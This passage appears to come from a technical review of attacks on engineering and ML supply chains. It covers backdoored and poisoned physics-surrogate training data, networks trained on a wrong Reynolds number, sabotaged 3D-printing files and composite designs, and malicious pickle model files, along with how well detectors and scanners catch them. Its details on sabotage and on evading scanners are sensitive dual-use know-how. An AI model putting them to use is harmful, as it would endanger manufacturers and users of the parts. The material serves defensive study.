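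Liu and Liang propose defending against the relinking attack with a signed record for every training pair, made before anyone repackages the data. The record would hold the sample's identifiers, the parameter, the solver version, and hashes of the input and the solution. Software loading a poisoned pair would then find that the trigger has changed the input's hash and that the solution's hash belongs to a record with a different parameter. A signed manifest of whole files would miss the attack if someone signed the manifest after the relinking. The proposal is a sketch, untested against attackers, and it fails if the attacker controls the signing.

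Without such records, a customer who has the solver can still check a random sample. If 5% of the pairs are poisoned, rerunning the solver on 59 randomly chosen pairs has a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned pair, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. If 0.5% are poisoned, the same chance requires about 600 pairs. The customer must take the parameter from the specification, because the attacker may also have changed the value stored with the sample.

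### Networks trained on the wrong equation

A physics-informed neural network can be trained without an archive of solutions. Its developer specifies the governing equation and boundary conditions, and training adjusts the network until its output nearly satisfies them at many sample points. The residual is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation at a point. The training loss is the average squared residual plus the average squared error at the boundary, and developers often take a low loss as a sign that the solution is correct.

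McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, changed one number in the equation before training. Their most striking case is a standard test problem, a square box of fluid whose lid slides sideways and sets the fluid turning. In dimensionless form, the steady flow satisfies

(u·∇)u + ∇p − (1/Re)∇²u = 0,

where u is the velocity and p the pressure. Re is the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. The intended value was 400. Using 800 instead halves the coefficient 1/Re from 0.0025 to 0.00125 and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

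The table gives averages over three training runs. The last column compares each network's solution with that of a network trained at 400.

| Reynolds number used in training | Training loss | Difference in solution |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (intended) | 0.0088 | – |
| 420 | 0.0089 | 32% |
| 440 | 0.0082 | 26% |
| 480 | 0.0084 | 40% |
| 600 | 0.0089 | 56% |
| 800 | 0.0071 | 71% |

The network trained at 800 had a lower loss than the correct one, although its solution differed by 71%. Each loss measures how well a network satisfies the equation it was trained on, so comparing the losses cannot show which equation was right.

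The 71% probably overstates the effect of the wrong number. Raising the Reynolds number from 400 to 420 should hardly change the real flow, yet the networks differed by 32%, and that figure varied widely between runs. Much of the difference must come from training, which can settle on a different solution each time. McShannon and Dietrich do not report how much two correct networks at 400 differ from each other, or compare the networks at 400 with an independent solution. They did make that second comparison at a Reynolds number of 100, and even the correct network had an error of 19.7% in the vertical velocity.

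Other research also suggests that a low loss is weak evidence of a correct flow in this problem. *NeuralFlowNet* (2026) found that ordinary physics-informed networks failed to capture the flow in the box at high Reynolds numbers. In *Regional accuracy of physics-informed neural networks in deep lid-driven cavities* (2026), correctly specified networks reached a very low loss at a Reynolds number of 3,000, but their flow was wrong between the sample points. Measuring the residual at new points revealed that error, but it would not reveal a wrong Reynolds number, because a network can satisfy the wrong equation everywhere.

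The damage also depends on the equation. For Burgers' equation, tripling the viscosity changed the solution by only 8%. In the worst case found in a rough search, setting the Reynolds number for the box to 40 instead of 100 changed the solution by 128%, while the loss was still only 0.004. A mistyped setting has the same effect as a deliberate attack.

### Six checks that failed and one that worked

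McShannon and Dietrich tested six ways to detect the wrong parameter, mostly on the box of fluid with an intended Reynolds number of 100.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Measure the residual using the intended Reynolds number | The wrong network's residual was 3.3 times the correct one's, but a user needs to know what is normal, and the signal weakens at higher Reynolds numbers |
| Train three networks with the same wrong setting and see whether they agree | They differed more from each other than from the correct network |
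| Compare the suspect with networks trained at slightly different Reynolds numbers | It differed from the group less than the group's members differed from each other |
| Recover the Reynolds number by gradient descent | The answer depended on the starting guess |
| Check that the flow neither creates nor destroys fluid | The wrong network did worse than the correct one at low Reynolds numbers, but better when trained at 800 instead of 400 |
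| Compare the training loss with a correct network's | The wrong network's loss was 2.7 times as high in one case at 100, but lower than the correct network's at 400 |

The first check came closest, and the successful method extends it. The user keeps the trained network fixed, calculates the residual for a range of Reynolds numbers, and finds the value at which it is smallest. The reason this works is visible in the equation. Write A for (u·∇)u + ∇p and B for ∇²u, both calculated from the network's output. The average squared residual at a trial value of Re is

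mean(|A − B/Re|²),

which is smallest when

1/Re = mean(A·B) / mean(B·B).

If training has made A nearly equal to B/800, the minimum will be near 800, whatever value the supplier states. The user does not need a correct network for comparison.

For networks trained at 100, the minimum fell between 100 and 105 in three runs. For networks trained at 150, it fell between 145 and 155. The method also recovered the wrong viscosity in Burgers' equation and the wrong diffusion rate in a convection-diffusion problem. It requires little computation, since the researchers tried only 31 values and did no retraining.

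Oddly, gradient descent failed at nearly the same task. The paper describes the network as frozen in one place and trainable in another. If it was frozen, both methods had to find the lowest point on the same sort of curve, so the failure probably came from how gradient descent searched, not from a lack of information.

To use the sweep, the user has to know which parameter might be wrong and roughly what range to try. The suggested rule accepts any minimum within 25% of the stated value, so it would pass a network trained with a 20% error, although the results suggest a stricter rule would work. For the box of fluid, the researchers demonstrated the sweep only for 100 against 150, not for the case at 400 with the 71% difference. They also did not test it on a wrong shape or boundary condition, which would need a different calculation.

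Comparing the networks with a trusted solution also identified the wrong one. Against a published benchmark for a Reynolds number of 100, the network trained at 150 had about twice the correct network's error in horizontal velocity and 1.7 times its error in vertical velocity. But a company that has a trusted solution for its own design has little need for the network.

### Attackers who respect the physics

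*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) examines water plants that jointly train software to detect abnormal operation. Before accepting a plant's data, the system tests whether the readings obey known physical relationships, such as a tank's level rising when more water enters than leaves. The test can exclude poisoned data only if they contradict a relationship that the plant's sensors cover, so an attacker who knows the test can try to craft data that pass it. Attackers who adjusted their data to pass still did substantially less damage than they could have done without the test.

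That result is useful because measurements of this kind are rare. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews earlier research on false sensor data and concludes that physics has mostly helped attackers, who use it to make false readings more convincing. It found no study that measured how much a strict conservation law limits an attacker's choices.

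Statistical checks have a similar weakness. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) concerns models that predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. The researchers compared each recorded step with the prediction of a clean reference model and raised an alarm when the differences accumulated. The check detected aggressive poisoning but was less effective when the attacker kept each false step close to the expected one. It also required a clean reference model, which a company relying on a partner's data may not have.

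*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) reports attacks on the inputs of trained surrogates for heat and coolant flow in nuclear plants. Altering fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the surrogates' error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, even though the altered readings stayed within the sensors' calibrated ranges and obeyed conservation laws at the boundaries. The surrogates had not been poisoned, so better control of the training data would not have prevented these errors.

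The most effective checks used specific knowledge about the task. The augmented layouts relied on a simulator that could label new designs, and the sweep relied on knowing the exact equation and the intended Reynolds number. General rules, such as the requirement that a flow conserve fluid, were much less useful because many wrong answers also satisfy them.

### From small tests to production

The experiments are much smaller and simpler than industrial work. Liu and Liang used grids of 64 points in one dimension and 24 by 24 in two, with only 128 training samples for the Navier-Stokes equations. A production simulation may use millions of points on an irregular mesh. Companies often transfer results from one mesh to another before training, which might blur a trigger that is five points wide. Liu and Liang also tested only one, fairly visible type of trigger, and a larger model might learn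 a fainter one. They do not claim that their results carry over to industrial systems.

The chip experiments used many more samples, but all the layouts came from one open-source circuit and a freely available design kit for 45-nanometre chips. Industrial datasets did not include the simulation settings that Liu and colleagues needed to label new clips. Their study also does not establish how many hidden hotspots would get past a company's other checks before manufacture. If the company simulates the whole layout again at the end, the attack wastes time but does not produce faulty chips.

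None of the three main studies followed an error through to a finished product. To do so for the wrong-physics backdoor, researchers would have to let a design program choose a shape using the poisoned surrogate, then build or fully simulate that shape. The attack could still fail if the designer noticed an absurd result or the program never produced an input with the trigger.

There is some evidence that faults planted in simulation can carry over to real equipment. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attack on robots that learn by trial and error in a simulator supplied by someone else. The malicious simulator could neither read nor change the rewards that guided the learning, but it still planted a backdoor, which also worked on a real wheeled robot.

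## Experiments with altered design and manufacturing files

Researchers in 3D printing have followed an altered design file through to a broken part, since plastic parts are cheap to print and destroy. The simulation studies did not go as far as a finished product. Researchers in 3D printing have also tested whether a manufacturer can spot an altered file without the original, and whether sensors can detect when a printer departs from its instructions.

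### From CAD model to machine instructions

A CAD model describes exact shapes, such as a cylindrical hole 10 millimetres across. Before printing, software usually converts the model to an STL file, which describes only the part's surface, as a mesh of flat triangles. If the mesh gives the hole 36 flat sides, they depart from the true circle by up to 0.02 millimetres, which seldom matters. The larger loss is that the file does not record that those sides form a hole, what the hole's tolerance is, or which unit of length applies.

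A program called a slicer then cuts the mesh into thin layers and writes G-code, the list of commands that the printer follows. A typical command moves the nozzle to a given point while pushing out a given length of plastic filament. Others set the temperature or fan speed. The G-code for a bracket describes many short lines of plastic but doesn't mark which ones surround a bolt hole. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, turns the commands into electrical signals for the motors and heaters.

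Beckwith, Naicker and colleagues (2021) explain in *Needle in a Haystack* that a company printing parts for others may receive only the G-code. The company then has no original to compare the file with and cannot easily make one. Other researchers have rebuilt approximate shapes from G-code and calculated their strength, but Beckwith and colleagues describe this as difficult and computationally intensive.

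There is also no single correct G-code file for a part, because turning the part slightly before slicing produces a different file. Ali, Cano and Ahmed (2025), in *Machine learning-based early detection of malicious G-code manipulations in 3D printing*, show that even different versions of the same slicer set different temperatures and fan speeds for the same design. A customer who kept the STL file, the slicer version and all the settings could slice the part again and compare the results, but the manufacturer usually lacks at least one of these.

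### The dr0wned experiment

*dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2016) was the first full demonstration of sabotage through a design file, from breaking into a computer to destroying the machine that used the part. Earlier researchers had shown separately that hidden voids weaken printed parts and that printing software has security flaws.

In the experiment's scenario, the victim prints replacement drone propellers at home on a desktop printer that cost about $1,250. The researchers broke into the computer that controlled the printer and replaced the propeller's design file with one containing a small internal flaw. The printed propeller looked normal and fitted the drone.

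In the laboratory, the researchers taped the drone to a table and increased the speed of its motors. A propeller printed from the original design ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes. A sabotaged one broke at 10,457 revolutions per minute after about ten seconds. In flight tests, the drone flew normally for more than five minutes with four original propellers. With one sabotaged propeller, it flew for 1 minute 43 seconds, until the propeller broke during the fourth rapid climb. The fall destroyed a motor and the camera and cracked the casing.

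The delay made the sabotage more damaging, because a propeller that broke immediately would have failed on the ground. To achieve it, the researchers had to print and test several versions on the same models of printer and drone as the victim's, since some flaws had no effect and others broke the propeller within seconds. A saboteur would find it much harder to obtain the equipment needed to test an aircraft part. The researchers describe only one flight with a sabotaged propeller, which shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

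A check of the designer's signature before slicing would have exposed the replacement.

### What a hobby printer shows about industrial parts

Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks could succeed against industrial printers that make metal parts for safety-critical systems. Industrial designs also pass between companies and through ordinary computers, so an attacker could reach the files in much the same way. Metal printing also gives an attacker more to alter, because the printer forms the metal's internal structure as it builds the shape. A change in the laser's energy or path can weaken a part even if its shape is correct.

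However, the propeller only had to pass a quick look from its owner. Manufacturers often treat metal parts with heat and high pressure, which can close small internal voids, and they usually scan functional parts before delivery. The experiment did not test whether a flaw small enough to survive these steps would still cause a failure at a time useful to an attacker.

*Cybersecurity in Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), a set of university slides, notes that visual inspection cannot find a part's internal defects and that measuring its exterior does not test its internal strength. Ultrasound works better on some shapes than others. CT scanning detects internal defects but is slow and expensive, and destructive testing uses up the part. *Enhancing Power Side-Channel Detection of Attacks to Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes some hidden voids as undetectable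 by conventional inspection. This is probably true of routine checks, but it is too strong if conventional inspection includes CT.

Testing a random sample is cheaper, but *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) warns that altered firmware could weaken only some of the parts. If one part in 100 is weak and the manufacturer tests 20 to destruction, the chance that none of the 20 is weak is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

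### Finding altered G-code without the original

Beckwith and colleagues tested how well a manufacturer could find altered G-code by examining the files alone. Three of the researchers formed a red team, which changed some files in ways meant to weaken the printed part. The other six formed a blue team, which had to find those files without seeing the originals.

The first set contained 180 files for a plastic test bar, each sliced at a different angle, and the red team had altered two. The blue team found both by counting commands. The second set contained 4,320 files for a bracket. The red team had altered 60 of them, applying each of six methods to ten files.

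| Blue team's method | Altered files found, out of 60 | Sound files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Count one type of movement command | 29 | 21 |
| Count two types and examine the filament values | 50 | 0 |
| Reduce each file's command counts to two numbers and group similar files | 28 | 7 |
| Group files by how densely they cluster | 35 | 7 |

The blue team's best method found 30 files by their unusual numbers of commands, and 20 more because their filament values had more or fewer than the usual five decimal places. The differences in decimal places were a side effect of the red team's editing, and a different editing program might not produce them.

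The ten files that all four methods missed had the same alteration, a uniform 50% cut in the amount of plastic. Beckwith and colleagues suggest that the algorithms missed the change because it affected the whole file evenly, without any sudden jump. The number of movement commands also stayed the same.

Even so, the total length of filament should have been about half that of the other brackets. The blue team had extracted this figure, and the paper does not explain why it did not lead them to the altered files. Earlier research had suggested that this alteration would be the most obvious one in a finished part. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (Hasan, Sternhagen and Roy, 2026) reports tests in which a reduced flow of plastic cut one part's weight from 6.03 to 4.32 grams, a difference that a kitchen scale would have detected. Weighing works only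 if the manufacturer knows the correct weight, and it would miss sabotage that moves plastic within the part.

The exercise was also easier than real work in two ways. Every file in a set described the same part, whereas a printing company may receive hundreds of unrelated designs. Also, only 1.4% of the bracket files were altered. If most had been, the unaltered files would have looked unusual. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) calls the results promising but notes that researchers could still investigate how well the methods work on other kinds of alteration.

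Ali and colleagues used varied designs and slicer settings to train software that recognises suspicious G-code. A neural network classifies a whole layer at a time to detect changes to the flow of plastic, which can extend over many commands. Other models classify single commands to detect changes to temperature, fan speed or layer height. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered items found with the share of alarms that are correct. The best score for flow changes was 91.3%, and scores for the other changes ranged from 81.6% to 99.3%.

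This approach can flag a file that was already bad when someone signed it. But a designer may deliberately make one region of a part less dense than another, and the resulting G-code can resemble sabotage. An alarm therefore doesn't prove an attack, but it is a reason to ask the customer about the file.

### Composite parts

Aircraft makers build many load-bearing parts from carbon-fibre composite, which is made of thin sheets, or plies, bonded together. Each ply is strongest along its fibres, so designers orient the plies at different angles to carry loads from different directions. Machines now lay the plies for many large parts from a design file.

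In *Optimal Sabotage Attack on Composite Material Parts*, Ranabhat, Clements and colleagues (2018) calculated what would happen if an intruder altered those angles. They simulated a 34-ply wing spar for a 20-seat craft and assumed it could bear 1.5 times its expected load before any ply failed. Turning 26 plies by at most 11 degrees each removed this safety margin entirely. Changing only 14 plies had the same effect, but some had to turn by as much as 33 degrees.

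The altered spars also failed more suddenly. In the original, four plies failed at a load of 2,166 newtons per metre and eight more at 2,628, but the spar did not fail completely until 4,125. Pilots or maintenance crews might notice the early damage before then. In every altered design, the first plies failed below 1,500 newtons per metre and the rest followed almost immediately.

An inspector who measured every ply by hand might notice a 33-degree rotation but could miss one of 11 degrees. Automated optical inspection is more precise, but it compares each ply with the design file, which the intruder may have changed.

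Ranabhat and colleagues suggest detecting the altered plies with a vibration test, which aircraft makers already perform for other reasons. A part's natural frequency is proportional to the square root of its stiffness, and the altered plies make the spar less stiff. They calculate that the original spar would have a natural frequency 4% to 14% higher than the altered versions. They doubt that a test could reliably distinguish the smaller differences from ordinary manufacturing variation. They did not build or break a spar, so the figures depend on the material model and the simple stretching load they assumed.

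### Listening to the printer and measuring its current

Even a correct file can produce a bad part if someone has altered the printer. *FLAW3D* (2021) describes an attack that weakens printed parts through the printer's start-up software, which runs before the firmware. A signature on the G-code would remain valid. In *Defeating Cyberattacks on 3D Printers*, Mehdi Javanmard of Rutgers University notes that customers who outsource their printing have no access to the printers and cannot check for defects too small to see. Researchers have therefore tried to verify the printer's physical behaviour.

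In *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing* (2017), Belikovetsky, Solewicz and colleagues recorded the motors of a desktop 3D printer with a phone placed beside it. Their software reduces each short stretch of sound to three numbers and compares them with those from the same moment in a reference recording. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For 12 of 15 identical cubes, the score stayed mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. One of the other three started out of sync with the reference and would have caused a false alarm.

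The software detected a single added or missing command because the change put the rest of the recording out of step. It also detected the sabotaged propeller from the 2016 experiment, because slicing the altered shape produced a different sequence of movements. It detected a movement that was 1 centimetre too long, but not one that was half a centimetre too long. More seriously, it missed a change in which the nozzle made its usual movements but deposited no plastic for part of the way. This would leave a gap in the part without changing the timing.

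Electric current is less sensitive to background noise. In *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing*, Moore, Gatlin and colleagues (2017) monitored the current to each motor of a desktop 3D printer. They detected every attack that changed the movement of the X and Y motors, with no false alarms.

Both methods need a recording of a print known to be good. The researchers who used sound suggest making one part, testing it to destruction, and only then signing the recording. This is reasonable for a run of 10,000 identical brackets but not for a single replacement part. The manufacturer also needs a new reference for each design.

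Software can avoid this by using the G-code to predict how the printer should behave. *Multi-Modal Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing* (2021) combines several sensors in this way and reports an overall accuracy of 98.15%. The researchers obtained that figure by comparing sensor data from normal prints with G-code they had altered afterwards, so they did not print the altered parts. They then tested a sabotaged gear and wrench, and detected both.

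Cameras can inspect each layer before the next one covers it. Ranabhat and colleagues cite an experiment in which machine learning detected anomalies with 96.1% accuracy from images and 91.1% from sound. But cameras need a clear view of the part, and changes in lighting or camera angle make them harder to calibrate.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*WattShield* (Ahsan and Ahmed, 2025) replaces the separate sensors on each motor with one inexpensive sensor that measures the whole printer's current. Its software separates the heaters' signal from the motors' signal, then compares both with what the G-code requires. Because the software learns how the printer behaves rather than how a particular part sounds or looks, it can check the first print of a new design.

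Ahsan and Ahmed tested the system against nine firmware attacks from earlier research. Five targeted the printed part. The other four stole a design, damaged the printer or polluted the air around it, and the system recorded these in a log that a person would have to read. Ahsan and Ahmed count all nine as detected. The shortest movement the system could detect was 1 millimetre, so it could miss finer changes. It raises an alarm when its estimate of the print bed's temperature is wrong by more than 5°C, or the nozzle's by more than 15°C, so smaller temperature changes could also go undetected.

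Hasan and colleagues avoided extra sensors by using the logs that printers already produce. They trained software on 98,720 samples from normal prints on two desktop printers, then tested it on new samples from normal and sabotaged prints. It flagged 96.14% of the samples from sabotaged prints and 5.01% of the normal ones. The researchers had set the threshold so that about 5% of normal samples would exceed it. If only one sample in 100 came from a sabotaged print, about five alarms in six would be false, so a factory would need to combine many samples before stopping a machine.

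The logs also come from the system under attack. Hasan and colleagues assume that the intruder fully controls the computer that runs the printer, so the intruder might be able to falsify the logs too. Some of the firmware in Ahsan and Ahmed's tests similarly reported a normal temperature while the print bed was too cold. A separate current sensor does not depend on the printer's reports. *Firewall3D* (Ghazi Asgar and Reddy, 2026) also proposes separate hardware to defend printers against altered firmware.

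### What monitoring adds to a file signature

The table compares a signature on the G-code with two kinds of monitoring, assuming that each works as intended and that the change is large enough to detect.

| Change | Signature on the G-code | Current compared with the G-code | Sound compared with a tested print |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the signed G-code before printing | Catches | Misses, if the monitor also receives the replacement | Catches |
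| Altered firmware departs from the G-code | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| An insider weakens the design before anyone slices or signs it | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless testing the reference part exposes the weakness |

A current sensor complements a signature by showing whether the printer followed the approved G-code. Many manufacturers would need to add both, because most printer interfaces do not check the integrity of uploaded files, according to Hasan and colleagues.

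Monitoring also helps when an earlier job caused the harm. *Security Implications of Malicious G-Codes in 3D Printing* identifies 278 commands that an attacker could misuse, some of which can leave a printer misconfigured after the job ends. The next customer's file could then produce a bad part even if its signature is valid.

Besides buying sensors, the manufacturer has to calibrate the monitoring system, investigate false alarms and, for some methods, destroy a good part. Because monitoring happens during printing, an alarm may come after the machine has spent hours on an expensive part, whereas a failed signature check stops the job before printing starts.

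The recordings can also expose the design. *Turning Hearsay into Discovery* (2025) describes how to reconstruct an object's shape from signals given off by an industrial printer, and *QuietPrint* (2026) proposes a defence against reconstruction from sound. A manufacturer that keeps recordings to prove it printed a part correctly must therefore protect them as carefully as the design file.

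## Tests of the tools that check model files for malicious code

A file that holds a trained model can run malicious code on the computer that opens it, because several common formats contain instructions as well as numbers. Some tools reject files that call forbidden functions, others allow only functions on a permitted list, and a few run the model and monitor what it does.

### Why opening a model can run a program

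Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to a file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is in effect a small program, which the loading software runs step by step to rebuild the saved object. The steps can import Python functions by name and call them. A file for a surrogate model of a bracket would normally call functions that rebuild the model's arrays of weights, but a malicious file can call one that runs operating-system commands. The damage may therefore be done while the file is loading, before the user has run the model.

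Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but PyTorch, the main library for developing models, adopted pickle, and many developers still use the format. In March 2025, about 45% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face contained pickle files.

Some models also come with their own Python code because the standard libraries do not include their design. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes a safeguard in Hugging Face's software, which refuses to run this code unless the user sets an option called trust_remote_code, preferably after reading the code.

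TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, can save a model as a computation graph, which lists operations and the connections between them. Most operations do arithmetic, but some read or write files or use the network. A malicious graph can therefore steal a file while it calculates a prediction, using only the library's own operations.

Engineers often exchange simulation models as functional mock-up units (FMUs). An FMU is a zip archive containing a description of the model's inputs and outputs and, usually, a compiled library that the recipient's simulation program loads and runs. A supplier can use one to share a model of how a bracket vibrates without revealing the equations. The library is ordinary machine code, so it can do anything the simulation program can do unless that program isolates it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists 36 formats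 that its scanner, ModelShield, can check, and FMUs are not among them. Recipients of FMUs have to rely on general antivirus software, the supplier's signature, or a computer that holds no sensitive data.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released the Safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A Safetensors file holds arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, so the loading software only has to copy data. Independent auditors have examined the format. Kellas and colleagues consider it secure, and they know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a format designed for running models quickly.

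A file that holds only a model's weights is useless without code to calculate with them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that weights-only files shift the user's trust to the model's architecture, its custom layers and the code that prepares its inputs, all of which arrive separately. If someone alters the preparation code to reduce every load by a tenth, a surrogate model of a bracket will predict stresses that are too low, even though its weights file is intact.

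Safetensors also offers no protection against poisoned training data or a backdoor, because their effects are in the numbers themselves.

Developers who convert a model from pickle to another format often leave the old pickle file beside the new one. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of the language models Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file holding the training settings. A user who checked only the format of the weights might still open that file.

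### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

ModelScan and PickleScan, two widely used scanners, read a file's instructions without running them and flag the file if it calls a function on a list of dangerous ones. Such a list is hard to complete because Python and its libraries contain many functions that can do the same harm. Some functions on the lists also have legitimate uses. In a test on 252 harmless models, both scanners flagged the same 16 because their lists include a general-purpose function that harmless models often call.

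Attackers can exploit gaps in these scanners. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 22 ways that common libraries load pickle data, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, 89% of which got past even the best of the four scanners tested. They reported the gaps to the developers. Ali and Case later tested four static tools, which examine a file without running it, on 29 published evasion variants, many from that study. ModelScan caught 31% of the variants, PickleScan 48%, Fickling 62% and ModelAudit 66%.

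A list of permitted functions avoids this problem, because the loader blocks any function that is not on the list. PyTorch includes such a restricted loader and has used it by default since November 2024. Its list is short and the same for every model, so it also blocks harmless files. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader could not open. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the protection off so that their users' models would load.

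Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. The user states which library and type of model the file should contain. PickleBall then analyses the library's source code to find the functions needed to rebuild that type of model, and permits only those functions during loading. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds in tests. If the file refers to any other function, PickleBall replaces it with a placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder. A harmless model can therefore still load if it contains an unusual note about its training that the program never uses.

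Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and the same 252 harmless models, which came from 16 libraries. It blocked every malicious model but also blocked 51 harmless ones, or about 20%. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 malicious models, but it blocked 95 harmless ones.

The 20% refusal rate is an average across libraries with very different results. PickleBall loaded every harmless model from 11 of the 16 libraries, while 44 of its 51 refusals involved two generations of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models whose files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. PickleBall might therefore refuse none of a company's models or most of them, depending on the software the company uses. None of the libraries is for physical simulation, so the test does not show how many engineering surrogates PickleBall would refuse. The researchers also had to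 edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

### Watching what a model does

ModelShield records what a file's instructions do when they run, rather than checking what they look like. A program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. ModelShield loads the model in a separate process with limited resources, gives it made-up inputs of a suitable type, and records its system calls. It labels each call with the step that caused it, because loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of calls.

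ModelShield then compares the calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Reading a password file does not trigger an alarm unless the model then does something harmful, such as sending roughly the same number of bytes over the network. This strictness helps explain why it raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models.

Ali and Case used the tool to scan 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,560 of the models scanned there. Thirty ran programs or scripts that a model does not need to run, and 14 made suspicious outside connections or gave someone remote control. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware.

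They then ran the four static tools on the same 41 models. ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The first three had gaps in their rules or could not read some file formats. The three models ModelAudit missed were ones it never finished analyzing.

ModelShield is slower than the static tools, with a median time of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan and 0.06 for Fickling. The difference matters little to a company that receives a few models a week, but a large public site would need more computers, since one copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day.

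Digregorio and colleagues took the opposite approach with a similar tool, RE-MOAT. They listed the actions that harmless models perform while loading and running, which took only 27 entries for three machine-learning libraries, and the tool treats any other action as suspect. In a scan of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, it flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They had first excluded another 10,815 files that needed extra software to run. The scan also checked only what each model did while loading, whereas 19 of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's scan acted only after loading.

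### How the choice of test models changes the ranking

The 41 models are a poor basis for ranking ModelShield against the other tools. They include only malicious models that ModelShield found, so it scores 100% by definition and the static tools cannot score higher.

The table compares those results with results on the models that Kellas and colleagues collected. The figures for the four static tools and ModelShield come from Ali and Case, and the figures for the two restricted loaders come from Kellas and colleagues.

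| Tool | What it checks | Caught, of 84 malicious models | Wrongly rejected, of 252 harmless models | Caught, of ModelShield's 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden functions | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | Functions from trusted libraries | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted functions | 84 | 95 | Not tested |
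| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 84 | 51 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Behaviour | 47 | 0 | 100% |

ModelShield caught only 56% of the 84 malicious models, fewer than any other tool except Fickling. Kellas and colleagues took 82 of the models from earlier studies that had found them with scanners, and made the other two themselves to evade scanners. This collection is also biased, because it lacks malicious models that nobody had yet detected.

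A fairer test uses several tools to find the malicious models, as Ali and Case did on 10,000 models from their scan. The four static tools together flagged 565, and the researchers confirmed by hand that eight were malicious. The other 557 were false alarms, which is a drawback of using the static tools alone. ModelShield had caught five of the eight malicious models. Eight models are too few for a reliable rate, but the count of 41 for the full scan is probably too low.

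Test results also depend on how "malicious" is defined. Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT on nearly the same collection and found that 18 of the models labelled malicious did little more than print a message. They reclassified these and three others as harmless because none of the 21 damaged the computer. RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models (26.2%) under the original labels and none of 59 under the new ones. The change also worsened the results of competing tools, raising the number of harmless models that PickleBall wrongly refused from 52 to 73.

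Either definition can be reasonable. A public site that checks thousands of uploads a day may not want an alarm for every harmless demonstration. An engineering company that receives a surrogate model with hidden code should probably reject the model even if the code only prints a greeting, because whoever added the code could have made it do something worse.

Results can also depend on how researchers use a tool. Fickling caught two of the 84 malicious models in Ali and Case's test, but Digregorio and colleagues report that it missed none. The results probably differ because Ali and Case used Fickling to scan files, many of which it could not read, while Digregorio and colleagues used its option to restrict loading.

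*DITTO* (2026) describes a newer collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. It should allow a more precise measure of false alarms, but it has only eight more malicious models than the earlier collection.

### Payloads that stay dormant

ModelShield can detect only what a model does during the test. Of the 37 models it missed in Kellas and colleagues' collection of malicious models, 23 ran without doing anything it counts as harmful, and most of these only printed text. Four tried to use Windows, but ModelShield runs on Linux. Four failed with an error before doing anything. Five needed software that was not installed, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case had installed that software. The last one contained no malicious code.

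Few of these misses would have harmed a user on the test computer, but some could do so on other computers. Much design and simulation software runs on Windows, so an attacker targeting engineers would have good reason to write malicious code for Windows. A company that uses behaviour monitoring should test models on the operating system and with the software that its engineers use.

An attacker can also make the code wait, for example until a certain date or until it reaches a particular company's network. Code that waits for a particular input is hard to expose, as a backdoor is, because ModelShield's made-up inputs are unlikely to include the right one. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no malicious models that tried to evade monitoring in this way. That is weak evidence that none exist, because a model that succeeded would be hard to find.

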